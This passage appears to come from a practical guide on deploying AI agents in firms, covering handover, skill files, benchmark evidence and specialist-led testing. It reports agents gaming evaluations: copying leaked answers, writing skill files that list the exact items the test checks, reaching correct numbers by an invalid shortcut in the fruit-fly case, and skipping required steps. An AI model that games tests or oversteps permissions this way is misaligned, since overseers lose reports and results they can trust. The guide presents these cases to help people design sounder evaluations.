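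A company's knowledge can also reach its competitors through the provider. Forrester reports that Tata Consultancy Services has agreed to contribute reusable skill files and plugins for Anthropic's Claude Code, starting with claims assessment and lending advice. Providers have always learned from their customers, and this improves their products. But before an engineer arrives and claims handlers spend weeks explaining their exceptions, an insurer should decide which of those exceptions the provider may include in products for other insurers.

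Much of the case for embedded engineers comes from sellers or their backers. OpenAI and Anthropic made it when announcing new businesses, and neither announcement gives a failure rate or compares customers with and without such engineers. Uber reported on its own project, and Forrester sells research on the subject. Oracle also sells AI systems, but its study reports the failures in detail.

### Whether an agent can do the engineer's job

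Liu and colleagues found that, across all 15 models in the Oracle study, the agents playing the engineer recovered 60 per cent of the facts missing from the customer's opening request. In about 1,950 of the roughly 2,800 failures, the fact never came up in the conversation, so the agents missed more facts by not asking about them than by forgetting the answers.

A more detailed opening request did not reliably help agents uncover the facts that every version of the request left out. Anthropic's models uncovered 54 per cent of these facts with the most detailed request and 71 per cent with the vaguest. Other models uncovered about 30 per cent in both cases. A customer who gives an agent a thorough brief should therefore still expect questions, and should worry if there are none. These percentages are approximate because a language model did the scoring. A person rechecked 51 of its verdicts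 on whether an agent had recovered a fact and agreed with 71 per cent of them.

The table compares the human engineer's system with the only two of the agents' eight main attempts that met all three targets.

| | Correct on a standard test | Real queries that failed to compile, out of 100 | Time within which 90 per cent of responses arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | At least 60% | At most 10 | Under 15 seconds |
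| Human engineer | 79.9% | 6 | 9.3 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with separate planning | 76.1% | 9 | 11.2 seconds |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, planning as it went | 71.6% | 6 | 12.6 seconds |

Results also varied from run to run. GPT-6.1 Sol made six attempts, three with each planning method, and only one met every target. Two of the others stopped because the agent couldn't obtain a password or access key, which an employee could probably have supplied in minutes. With someone available to solve such problems, an agent might score much higher than it does alone.

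The study covers one engagement and a simulated customer, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may not represent other organisations. Anthropic's models, which did best at finding requirements, were not used for the building. The agents also could not watch someone work, as Uber's engineers do first, and so could not notice habits such as telephoning the plumber. For now, an agent seems most useful as the engineer's assistant, drafting questions and trying out designs, while a person watches the work and checks the list of requirements.

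### What a handover must leave behind

An engineer who leaves can take much of what they learned with them. IBM maintains that a customer's staff pick up the skills by working alongside the embedded team and don't need a presentation at the end. That is plausible if the customer assigns someone to work with the team, but a claims handler who answers questions for two hours a week will not learn to repair a harness. Forrester says the software consultancy Pivotal Labs stayed with its clients until they could carry on without it. The deployer can ask for the same and, before the engineer starts, name the employee who will take over.

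The table lists what the insurer in the 12-week example should have at the end, and how to check each item before the engineer leaves.

| What must stay | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Code, harness settings and connections, in accounts that the insurer owns | An employee rebuilds the agent from them without help |
| Skill files and the reasons behind their rules | A handler who did not help to write them changes one rule correctly |
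| Test cases, agreed answers and past results | An employee reruns the tests and gets similar results |
| Open decisions and the temporary choices made in their place | The head of claims confirms or changes each one |
| A list of passwords, access keys and permissions | The IT department removes the engineer's access and the agent still works |
| Instructions for reading the logs, controlling costs and stopping the agent | The overseer stops and restarts it |
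| A named owner with hours set aside for upkeep | The owner's manager has agreed to the hours |
| The right to use and change all of this, and limits on reuse elsewhere | The risk officer finds both in the contract |

Open decisions are easy to leave out of the records because the engineer has usually found a way round them. In the Oracle project, the customer set a 15-second limit on responses but never decided which steps counted towards it. For one attempt, Liu and colleagues timed the model's reply but not the database's execution of the command. The result was 16.2 seconds, which narrowly missed the limit under a timing rule the customer had not agreed to. Because the records still marked the rule as undecided, a later team could tell a change in the definition from a change in the system's speed. Without that note, the next engineer might spend weeks speeding up the model unnecessarily.

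The insurer can test the whole handover by having the engineer stay away for a week before the contract ends. In that week, its staff should make a real change, such as adding new policy wording, and deal with at least one failure. Anything they have to ask the engineer about is still missing from the handover.

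## Recording what specialists know so that an agent can use it

The insurer's handover list includes skill files, the written instructions for its agent. To write them, someone must first find out what the claims handlers know, only part of which is in the claims manual.

Managers faced this problem long before AI. In the early twentieth century, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor had managers watch and time American factory workers, who had learned their methods from one another or through practice. The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026) treats Taylor's work as a precedent for training AI on what employees know.

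Ordinary records leave out much of what specialists know. A claims system has fields for the decision and the amount, but none for the invoice detail that made the handler suspicious. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a report by a Chinese company on its own software for recording expertise, says such records tend to omit which cues matter, why a judgement was reasonable, and when a familiar approach stops working. Interviewing experts recovers only part of this. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) points out that interviews depend on experts putting their own reasoning into words, while much of what they know shows only in what they do.

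The gap causes problems when few people have the knowledge. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) describes a division of GKN Aerospace that makes parts for jet engines. Its new engineers may understand the principles but not which in-house tools to use in which order. Experienced engineers know the method but may lack the time to keep up with changes in the tools. When software can't handle a change in the data, the firm depends on a few experts to adapt the work by hand, which is a problem whenever they are away.

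### Ways of drawing it out

Watching a handler at work reveals habits that the handler wouldn't think to mention, such as the phone call to the plumber. But it is likely to miss rare events. For example, an engineer who spends two days in the claims office in June won't see how handlers deal with claims for frozen pipes.

By going through past cases with a claims handler, an engineer can cover a whole year in an afternoon. The engineer can hide the outcome of a closed claim, ask the handler to decide it aloud, and then ask which fact would have changed the answer. The engineer will usually learn more from claims that customers disputed or handlers passed to a supervisor than from routine ones. A language model can also analyse a large number of an expert's past decisions and describe the pattern, as *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* proposes. The description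 will include the expert's mistakes and shortcuts as well as their expertise, so a handler should still review it.

Asking about exceptions helps show where a rule stops applying. If a handler says that a plumber's price should be close to the local average, the engineer should ask when it shouldn't be. *KUPAS MASTER* sorts the answers into rules, constraints, best practices, negative examples, corner cases and skills. The report is weak evidence that the company's product works, but its categories make a useful checklist because people volunteer rules more readily than examples of what not to do.

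Finally, the specialist can correct a draft. Many people find it easier to spot a wrong instruction than to state the right one. A handler who reads "reject any price more than 20 per cent above average" may object that plumbers charge double at night. The engineer should show the specialist the agent's work on real claims as well as the draft, since some gaps in the instructions appear only in the results.

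### The Siemens case

In *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs*, Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026) used several of these methods at Siemens. Engineers there use simulation software to search for good designs, such as a battery that is both light and stiff. Many struggled to choose charts that showed the results clearly, and relied on a few experts for help.

The researchers interviewed one specialist in the simulation software and one in data visualisation for 60 to 90 minutes each. They kept the interviews separate so that neither expert would influence the other. They asked each expert to describe their usual process step by step, then gave them example tasks to bring out rules they had not mentioned.

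Some of the answers were if-then rules. The simulation expert always checked first whether the search had converged, meaning that the results had settled, because a study isn't finished until they have. The team turned this rule into Python code. Other answers were judgements about what makes a chart readable, and the team wrote those into the model's instructions. For example, a chart of the search's history should show at most two variables, with solid lines for those that have converged and dashed lines for the rest. The first charts were still uninformative, so the team collected more rules on the three most common types of chart and tested again.

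Twelve people then scored the output on five tasks from 0 to 3. The agent averaged 2.60, while a language model that could look up manuals and code examples but lacked the experts' rules averaged 0.85. On one task, that model plotted 14 variables on a scale so large that every line looked flat. The agent also improved on one engineer's own chart, which used solid lines throughout and so hid which results had settled. It did not match an expert's chart of battery designs, which showed what was unusual about one outlying design, because it had no means of detecting outliers.

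That result took more effort than the two or three hours of interviews, because the lead researcher worked at Siemens and also drew on internal data and discussions. The evidence comes from one company, and some of the 12 evaluators had little experience of simulation, so a score of 3 from them doesn't prove expert quality. The comparison also tests the whole agent, including a component that sorts users' requests, rather than the experts' rules alone.

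### What a skill file contains

A skill file is usually a text file called SKILL.md in a folder of its own, which may also hold scripts and reference documents. An invented example for the burst-pipe claims might read:

```
name: burst-pipe-claims
description: Assess household claims for burst or leaking pipes
  up to £5,000. Not for floods, storms or subsidence.

1. Open the policy wording in force on the day the leak began.
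   Check exclusions against that document, not a summary of it.
2. If the leak may have begun before the cover did, stop and
   refer the claim to a handler.
3. If the invoice doesn't name the damaged room, ask the plumber.
4. Run scripts/compare_price.py. Don't estimate a fair price.
   For night call-outs, use the "emergency" setting.
   For repairs under £200, skip this step.
5. If the script fails, refer the claim. Don't write a new script.
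6. Recommend payment, or refer with reasons. Never reject a claim.

Owner: head of claims. Review by 1 March 2027.
```

Step 3 comes from watching a handler work, while step 2 and the night rate come from asking about exceptions. Step 6 records a decision by the head of claims. The harness should also block rejections and payments, in case the agent ignores the file. The file has a review date because recorded rules go out of date.

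At the start of a task, the harness gives the model only the name and description of each skill file. The model opens the full instructions if they seem relevant, and the scripts or reference documents when it needs them. If a description is vague, the model may not open a file that would have helped. Several harnesses can load the same format, so a firm that changes provider can keep its files, though it should test them again.

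### How much skill files help

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests skill files on 87 tasks across eight fields. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist more than an hour, and a program checks each answer. The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times on every task, with and without skill files that people had written. The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

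One task was to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without a file, agents improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9 per cent of the time. The pass rate rose to 68.5 per cent when they had a file that named the US Geological Survey's standard method and explained how to run it.

| Field | Gain in points | Pass rate with files | Pass rate without files | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
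| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8% | 42.0% | 14 |
| Media production | 24.1 | 47.4% | 23.3% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 48.4% | 29.5% | 7 |
| Industrial systems | 15.7 | 39.6% | 23.9% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3% | 19.1% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 53.0% | 40.5% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2% | 37.6% | 16 |
| Mathematics | 9.7 | 55.4% | 45.7% | 8 |

Li and colleagues attribute the differences to training data, which includes a great deal of software and mathematics but less about how to process scientific signals or analyse an intrusion. This is plausible, and it suggests that a file would help even more with a firm's private exceptions, which no public model has been trained on. But several fields have fewer than ten tasks, so the order of the fields could easily change.

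An ordinary firm should expect a smaller gain than 16.6 points, because the researchers rejected tasks on which files made no measurable difference and chose files from the best quarter by quality. Their files averaged 10.1 out of 12 on a quality scale, against 6.2 for the roughly two million they counted in public and commercial collections. The models they tested are also no longer the newest, but files still help later ones. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports that human-written files raised the pass rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna from 45.5 to 56.4 per cent on 83 of the same tasks.

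Short files helped more than long ones. Files of below-median length brought gains of 19.0 to 21.5 points, while the longest brought 0.7. Tasks with up to three files gained 18 or 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10.1. The figure for the longest files comes from only five tasks, which may have differed in other ways. The test also kept only about the latest 8,000 tokens of a run in the model's context, so a long file could crowd out the rest of the work. Length might matter less in a harness that keeps more.

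A better reason to keep files short is that they lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. In the tasks that the researchers examined, the file prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, replaced an approach the model already did well, or required software that the agent couldn't repair when it failed. Shortening the file won't fix these problems by itself. The file's author should also say when the method doesn't apply and give a simpler one, as the example does for repairs under £200. The most successful files supplied working scripts, exact formats and the quirks of particular data sources, which an agent could not have guessed.

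The researchers also had agents write their own skill files before starting. On the three combinations tested, the pass rate fell by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points compared with having no files. Bad advice was only part of the cause. In 10 of the 12 runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent doing the task never opened the files, and in another, writing them used up time meant for the task. Some files did contain errors, such as one for measuring vital signs by radar that omitted a cross-check included in the human version and set limits too loose to catch an implausible result. The drop is good evidence against having an agent write instructions once and trusting them untested, but weak evidence about files that someone tests and revises.

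### Written knowledge or calculation tools

*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) tested agents on 12 kinds of investment task. Human-made skill folders containing documents and tools raised the average score from 36.6 to 52.8 out of 100, while files that agents wrote for themselves raised it to only 37.1. The gain from the human-made folders could have come from either the documents or the tools. A second paper, *Knowledge or Calculator?* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026), separated the two.

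| Score out of 100 | Neither | Documents only | Tools only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 36.6 | 42.2 | 56.1 | 52.8 |
| Identifying a portfolio's risks | 2.3 | 38.2 | 2.9 | 33.2 |
| Estimating losses in a crisis | 1.7 | 8.6 | 46.9 | 28.1 |
| Choosing investments within set limits | 14.8 | 17.6 | 62.9 | 50.5 |

Tools mattered most for calculations, and documents for naming and sorting. The documents raised scores for identifying risks partly because they listed the exact labels that the scoring program accepted. When the researchers corrected the scoring, the gain from the full package on that task shrank from 37.6 points to 7.9 for the six models that ran without serious faults.

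Agents given both documents and tools scored lower than agents given only tools. Each agent had at most 12 turns, and reading the documents used some of them. The combined package also made access to the tools less direct, and a technical fault made many of one model's scripts time out. A firm should avoid making an agent read three pages before a two-step calculation, but it shouldn't conclude that instructions harm an agent that has good tools.

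Calculators still need specialists to choose the formula, decide which data to feed it and confirm that the answer is right, so a trusted tool already contains expert knowledge. At GKN Aerospace, an agent reads the written design practice and adapts to changes in the incoming data, while verified engineering software does the calculations. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues ran the agent ten times and found that its results met criteria that experts had defined. The insurer's equivalent would be written guidance for the agent on what counts as a sudden leak, and a script to compare plumbers' prices.

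Bek and colleagues also linked nine investment steps into one process, run by the older model GPT-4.1. The agent first copied the client's limits into its own format, and software then dropped several of them. All the later checks used the faulty copy and passed, yet none of the 33 portfolios met the client's real limits. When every step had correct inputs, all 33 met them. One model and one client can't show how common this failure is, but checking against the original limits takes little work. For the same reason, the agent goes back to the policy itself in step 1 of the claims file.

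### Files that improve automatically

The study by Tao and colleagues is the strongest evidence against relying on human authors. With GPT-6 Luna, the pass rate was 60.7 per cent using their automatically improved files and 56.4 per cent using the human-written ones. The improved files also did better when the researchers changed the model or the harness.

The method starts with a file that names the task but contains no advice specific to it. An agent attempts the task, and a second agent reads the record of the attempt, works out why it failed and rewrites the file. Each new version is tested and separately reviewed, and the process can produce up to four versions. The researchers used the same procedure to improve the rewriting agent's own instructions, which added almost five points. In one case, the agent found that a program was exporting parts of a 3D scene in the wrong positions and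 added a script to correct them, which raised the pass rate for that task from zero to 100 per cent.

The gain varied by field. The automatic files did far better in mathematics and software, but the human ones scored 17 points higher in cybersecurity, 10 in science and 11 in finance. With a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the automatic files scored slightly higher in finance, so these differences depend partly on the model.

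Other studies found mixed results. In *SkillEvolver* (2026), an earlier method scored 56.9 per cent, compared with 43.6 for human-written files, although the human files did better on about a quarter of tasks, typically those with specialised conventions. When Tao and colleagues ran the same method with a newer model, it scored slightly lower than the human files. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *MUSE-Autoskill* that, on the tasks their agent's files successfully covered, those files scored 85.2 per cent and the human files 81.2. Over all 75 tasks, the human files scored higher, by 59.7 per cent to 53.4.

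These comparisons are also somewhat unfair to the human authors, who wrote their files independently of the tests and could not revise them after each failure. A fairer comparison would give both sides the same results to learn from. It might be better still to start with the specialist's file and improve it automatically.

The method needs feedback. In the study by Tao and colleagues, a program scored every attempt, and the rewriting agent could read the training tasks' tests and reference solutions, which people had written for SkillsBench. The researchers accept that the method suits only work that a program can score reliably.

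Some firms already have such feedback, because they can run tests on software or check whether two sets of accounts balance. In those cases, an agent may well write better instructions than a specialist would, and take up little of anyone's time. The insurer has thousands of settled claims, but some may have been settled incorrectly. If handlers have been overpaying for night call-outs for years without a complaint, an agent following instructions tuned to their decisions will overpay too. To get a trustworthy score, specialists would have to agree on the right answers for a reference set of past claims. Automatic improvement would then save them from drafting and redrafting instructions, but they would spend some of that time marking cases.

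Someone should also read the finished file, as Tao and colleagues recommend. An agent that can see the test may write down the answers instead of a method. In SkillsBench, for example, the most clearly successful self-written file listed the exact items that the test would check.

### When specialists disagree

Siemens largely avoided this problem because its two experts covered different subjects, but the evaluators did disagree. On one chart, the agent averaged 2 out of 3, but the scores varied widely. Some evaluators marked it down for its choice of variables, while others liked the extra statistics. The engineer would have learned very little from the average about what to change.

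Two claims handlers who know the same work will sometimes disagree. The engineer can ask each of them separately to decide the same dozen closed claims, including some hard ones, and then bring them together to discuss only the claims they decided differently. If they relied on different documents, the skill file should name the right one. If one has met a rare kind of claim that the other hasn't, the file needs an exception for it, which a majority vote would have left out. If they interpret the policy wording differently, the head of claims has to choose, with legal advice where necessary.

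Compromise wording, such as "use judgement on slow leaks", is a poor solution because it hides the conflict and lets the agent settle it, perhaps differently each time. Until the head of claims decides, the instruction in the file should be to refer those claims to a person. Recording the reason for each decision also helps, because the next handler who disagrees can then tell whether the facts have changed.

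### Why specialists may hold back

Specialists may have good reasons not to tell an agent everything they know. Lee (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, asked knowledge workers to create materials from their own expertise and decide whether people or AI systems could reuse them. They thought about helping others when considering reuse by people, but with AI systems they worried about losing control, being replaced and how others would govern that use. Their decisions for people and AI systems differed mainly in whether they shared at all, rather than in what they shared.

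Employees often can't refuse so openly, and partial cooperation is harder to see. Gans and Landry (2026) note in *Training Your Replacement* that workers can leave out context, fail to label exceptions or deal with customers on channels that the firm doesn't record. Their example of resistance comes from Meta, which began recording employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens in April 2026 to train AI while it was cutting about 10 per cent of its workforce. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme, and by June Meta had scaled it back.

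In Gans and Landry's economic model, a worker's job ends once the AI has learned it. The threat of dismissal therefore motivates workers less, because those who cooperate will lose their jobs anyway. A firm that offers only wages has to pay more to get the same effort, and may train its AI more slowly as a result. In the model, a bonus on completion solves the problem if workers believe the firm will pay it, but there is no data on how real employees responded to such a bonus. The model also fits less well when a firm keeps its specialists. For example, an insurer that keeps its claims handlers to check the agent and take the hard claims isn't asking all of them to train themselves out of work.

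Before the interviews begin, the insurer's head of claims should tell the handlers what will happen to their jobs, put any promises in writing and set aside paid time for the work. Handlers should be able to see and correct the files that come from their interviews, and should know whether the provider may reuse them for other insurers. If the insurer plans to cut posts, it should expect to pay for the knowledge and should check the files against past claims, because if a file contains no awkward exceptions, somebody has probably left them out.

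## Testing an agent with specialists before release

The insurer's closed claims are as useful for testing its agent as for writing the skill files. The provider's general test scores can't replace tests on these claims. In the Oracle project, one system passed a standard test easily but failed on too many of the customer's real queries.

Before anyone collects cases, the head of claims should define what counts as a failure and which claims the agent will handle. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* argues that a statement about reliability needs evidence, a definition of failure and a description of the operating conditions. The definition should cover unacceptable methods as well as wrong results. For example, the burst-pipe agent would fail if it paid the right amount without opening the policy. Referring an unclear claim to a handler would count as a success.

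### Collecting cases and agreeing the answers

An engineer can start with a random sample of a full year's closed claims, then add rare or expensive kinds of claim that the sample missed. The engineer removes the original decision and everything written after it, because the agent could otherwise copy the outcome instead of working it out. The insurer should set aside some of the claims for use only in the final test. If one burst pipe led to five claims from the same block of flats, all five should be used for tuning or all five kept for the final test, since an agent tuned on four of them would be tested on a claim nearly the same as those it was tuned on.

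Two handlers then decide each claim separately, as they did for the skill file, and should again expect to disagree on some. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), specialists answered 500 questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, and agreed directly on 326 (65.2 per cent). Of the disagreements that went to adjudication, 39.2 per cent were equivalent answers, 36.4 per cent made no clinical difference, and only 8.4 per cent were clinically significant. The insurer can sort its handlers' disagreements in the same way and use the meeting to discuss the few that would change a payment.

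A simple percentage can make agreement look better than it is, because two people who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. On one group of true-or-false questions, the myeloma specialists agreed 75 per cent of the time, yet kappa was only 0.34. The answer to 72.5 per cent of those questions was "false", and two people who each answered "false" that often at random would agree about 60 per cent of the time. An insurer that pays nearly every burst-pipe claim will have the same problem, so it should read the disagreements as well as calculate kappa.

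Claims that still have no agreed answer should stay in the test, with "refer to a handler" as the right answer, to match the skill file. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that audit patients' records, the agent's job likewise includes recognising when a record can't settle the question.

Having two people mark hundreds of claims takes weeks. CliniCARE-Bench saved time by using several models to produce the reference verdicts for 750 cases, based on specifications that clinicians had validated. A clinical board then reviewed part of the set blind. The models may make the same mistake as the agent under test, and that mistake would then count as a correct answer.

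People who didn't help to build the test set should check a sample of its answers, however the insurer arrived at them. For *ObGynLongBench* (2026), three resident physicians each reviewed the same 100 of 1,500 test items and judged between 93 and 98 of the reference answers correct. Other sets have many more errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a standard customer-service test, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. A wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. Without the faulty tasks, the agents were more accurate and their confidence matched their results better.

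If hard claims are over-represented in the checked sample, the insurer has to weight the results. Suppose 90 per cent of the insurer's claims are routine and 10 per cent are hard, but the sample contains 50 of each. If the reviewer agrees with 98 per cent of the routine answers and 70 per cent of the hard ones, raw agreement is 84 per cent. Weighted by how often each kind of claim occurs, it is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 70, or 95.2 per cent. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of matching patients to clinical trials, applies the same correction to kappa. The weighted figure estimates agreement across all claims, but the handlers also need the separate figure of 70 per cent to see that the answers to hard claims need work.

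### The fruit-fly case

An agent can reach the agreed answer by a bad method. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe an example from their fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society. They observed a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists were testing agents on ordinary laboratory tasks.

In the experiment, a camera filmed fruit flies while a small LED went on and off. Tracking software estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame. The agent had to compare the flies' speeds with the LED on and off. The laboratory normally calculates each fly's average speed for each of the two conditions, then averages those figures across the group.

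The agent produced a tidy file, and its final numbers fell within the team's limits for a correct answer. At first the team believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its method, they found that it had skipped the calculation for each fly. It had picked one fly with a lot of labelled data and, in effect, used that fly's values for all the others. Passi and Singh record the verdict as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The chosen fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average.

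The method matters because flies differ. Suppose that five flies speed up by 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 5, so an agent that uses only the fly with the most data would get the average right if that were the third fly. In the next batch, the fly with the most data might barely react, and the same agent would report almost no effect. Even when the average is right, a biologist can't tell from one fly how much the others varied, and needs to know that before drawing conclusions about flies in general.

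An engineer who checked the file's format and compared the numbers with the answer key would have found nothing wrong. Finding the fault took someone who knew the normal method and read the record of the agent's work. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, uses similar knowledge in other tasks. For example, a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if a plot doesn't show them moving in opposite phase, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Some errors can't be caught even this way. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame and still produce a plausible plot.

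Once a specialist has noticed a fault, software can often look for it. For example, a program could count how many flies went into the average. At the insurer, an agent might compare a plumber's price with just one recent invoice that happens to be close to the local average. A handler would probably have to notice this the first time, but a script could then check every later run for a call to the price-comparison tool.

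### Sorting failures and writing scoring rules

The flies are one case from one laboratory, but a study at IBM suggests that the problem is common in business. In *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills*, Vo, Doshi and Sheinin (2026) had agents divide a company's revenue among nine software applications according to the computing resources each one used. In a related task, the agents also compared revenue with costs. Of 240 runs, 175 ended with the right numbers, but 162 of those failed at least one other check. In 66 of the 162, the agent had skipped a required phase or tool. Not all the failures were dangerous. The researchers wrote the rules themselves and didn't grade the breaches by severity. One rule penalised agents for using routine utilities, although all 162 runs still failed at least one other check when that rule was excluded.

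To find such faults, a handler and an engineer should read the full records of practice runs, including some that ended correctly, and sort the failures by cause. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* uses four levels of cause. In the claims office, if the search tool returns last year's policy, a component has failed and needs repair. If the agent skips the date check, the fault is in its working loop, and the harness can enforce the check. If the agent pays a claim that it may only recommend for payment, the fault is in its conduct, and the engineer should remove its permission to pay. If one agent gives another an incomplete summary of a claim, the fault is in how the agents work together, and passing on the original documents would help.

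Sorting also saves work, because one early mistake can cause several later ones. Vo and colleagues traced an average of 6.34 failed checks per run to 2.65 starting points, though they did not independently confirm that these were the true causes.

The handler can then turn the causes into scoring rules. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests counting a clinical audit as successful if the verdict is correct and the agent's method has no disqualifying fault. Specialists have to decide which faults are disqualifying. Rules that require one exact sequence of steps will fail agents that use another acceptable method. The insurer might require the agent to open the policy before it recommends payment, but let it compare prices before or after checking the dates.

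Writing the rules can also expose decisions that nobody has made. At IBM, the correct entry in the test was zero when the software couldn't divide a server's memory use among applications, but the tool could return a figure for the whole machine. The skill file didn't specify which to record. Marking the agent wrong in such a case is pointless until the process owner has chosen.

### Checking an automated judge

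Software can check the amount of a payment or whether the agent opened a document, but many teams use a second language model to judge things like the reasons in a refusal letter. They need to know how often specialists would agree with its verdicts. Vo and colleagues used a model for checks where exact matching was too strict. Two of them reviewed 60 of its verdicts and agreed with 57 (95 per cent), though with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86 to 98 per cent. The reviewers were also checking their own system, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was one of the models under test, so its verdicts may have been biased towards its own outputs.

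If 95 letters in 100 are good, a judge that passes every letter matches the handlers' marks 95 per cent of the time but catches no errors. The insurer should therefore test the judge on a set with plenty of bad letters, without showing it the handlers' marks, and measure separately how many bad letters it catches and how many good ones it rejects. If it catches only 12 of 20 bad letters, the engineer can rewrite its instructions and test it again on new letters. Until the judge does better, handlers should mark the letters themselves.

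### Keeping some cases unseen

Each time an engineer changes a skill file to fix a failed case, that case becomes weaker evidence of how the agent will do on new ones. Chatrath and colleagues therefore divide testing into two stages. The team uses one set of cases to choose the rule that decides which of the agent's results go to a person. It then freezes that rule and tests it on a separate set. If the result misses the target, the team must test any adjusted rule on new cases.

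The agent mustn't be able to find the answers either. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which updates the work of Rabanser and colleagues, describes three leaks in its own test. The agent could open a folder where each task's input file included the correct answer. The names of other folders revealed which public test it was taking. Copies of the answers were online, and in many cases the agent went straight to one. The insurer would have the same problem if its agent could look up a test claim's outcome in the live claims system.

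Instructions can also give too much away. The biology team argued about how much of the method to explain in its test prompts. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" to the agent, but a bare one left the agent to guess at the method. The choice is simpler for an insurer, which should test with the skill files the agent will have after release and with requests worded the way customers and handlers word them.

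### Four dimensions of reliability

An agent's accuracy on unseen cases is an average. Rabanser and colleagues use 12 metrics, in four groups, to examine the behaviour that this average summarises.

| Dimension | Question | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Run each task five times; compare the outcomes, the kinds and order of actions, and the cost |
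| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes and faults? | Reword each request five ways; make tools fail; change the format of the data |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is likely to be wrong? | Ask for its confidence after each task and compare this with the results |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how much harm follows? | Count the breaches and grade each by severity |

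The score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs on one task. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the agent is consistently wrong, so the score means little without the accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues adopted this formula in the final version of their paper to correct an earlier one, which gave zero to every task with mixed results.

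The final version also covers newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The newer models were more accurate than their predecessors, but those two were no more reliable on GAIA, a set of research tasks that involve web pages and files. Reliability also depends on the task. In Princeton's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for consistency on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. Most models handled tool failures well, but many were still sensitive to harmless rewording of the request. An insurer should therefore measure its own agent instead of relying on these scores.

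Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score. An agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 per cent would still have an excellent average.

Predictability depends on both calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it is right about 70 per cent of the time when it reports 70 per cent confidence. It discriminates well if it gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A well-calibrated agent could still report 70 per cent confidence for every claim, and then nobody could use its confidence to choose which claims to check. Recent models have become better calibrated, but their discrimination has not improved consistently.

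Discrimination can greatly affect staffing. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on the CliniCARE-Bench cases. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8 per cent of them and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5 per cent. To raise the combined accuracy of agent and reviewers to a target of 76 per cent, people would have had to review 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's.

Such a target is based on combined reliability, which is c × a + (1 − c) × h, where c is the share of cases the agent completes without review, a is its success rate on those cases, and h is the success rate on the cases people review. If the claims agent settles 70 per cent of claims alone and gets 98 per cent of them right, and handlers get 90 per cent of the rest right, the result is 0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 90, or 95.6 per cent. The insurer should measure h, because handlers receive the harder claims and may do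 worse on them than on their usual work.

### The arithmetic of repetition

An agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on each run has about a 43 per cent chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row, if the runs are independent. To have a 90 per cent chance of eight successes in a row, it would need to succeed 98.7 per cent of the time.

| Success rate on one run | Chance that 8 runs all succeed | Chance that 50 runs all succeed |
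|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 66% | 8% |
| 99% | 92% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Developers sometimes report the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. For an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the chance over eight attempts is above 99.99 per cent. This figure is relevant when software can identify a successful attempt, as tests can for a computer program, but not when an insurer's customer receives only one decision.

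Runs of the same task are often not independent. If an agent with an average success rate of 90 per cent always fails on one kind of claim, such as those from flats with shared pipes, and never on any other, it will succeed eight times in a row on 90 per cent of claims. The insurer can tell such an agent from one that fails at random by running each test claim several times. But running 50 claims eight times each doesn't replace testing a wider range of claims, because it doesn't show how the agent handles claims outside those 50.

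Independence also matters when one agent checks another. If each misses 10 per cent of errors, together they miss 1 per cent if their misses are independent, but still 10 per cent if they miss the same errors. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns against multiplying miss rates without evidence of independence, and cites research in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

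### The Era by Eon benchmark

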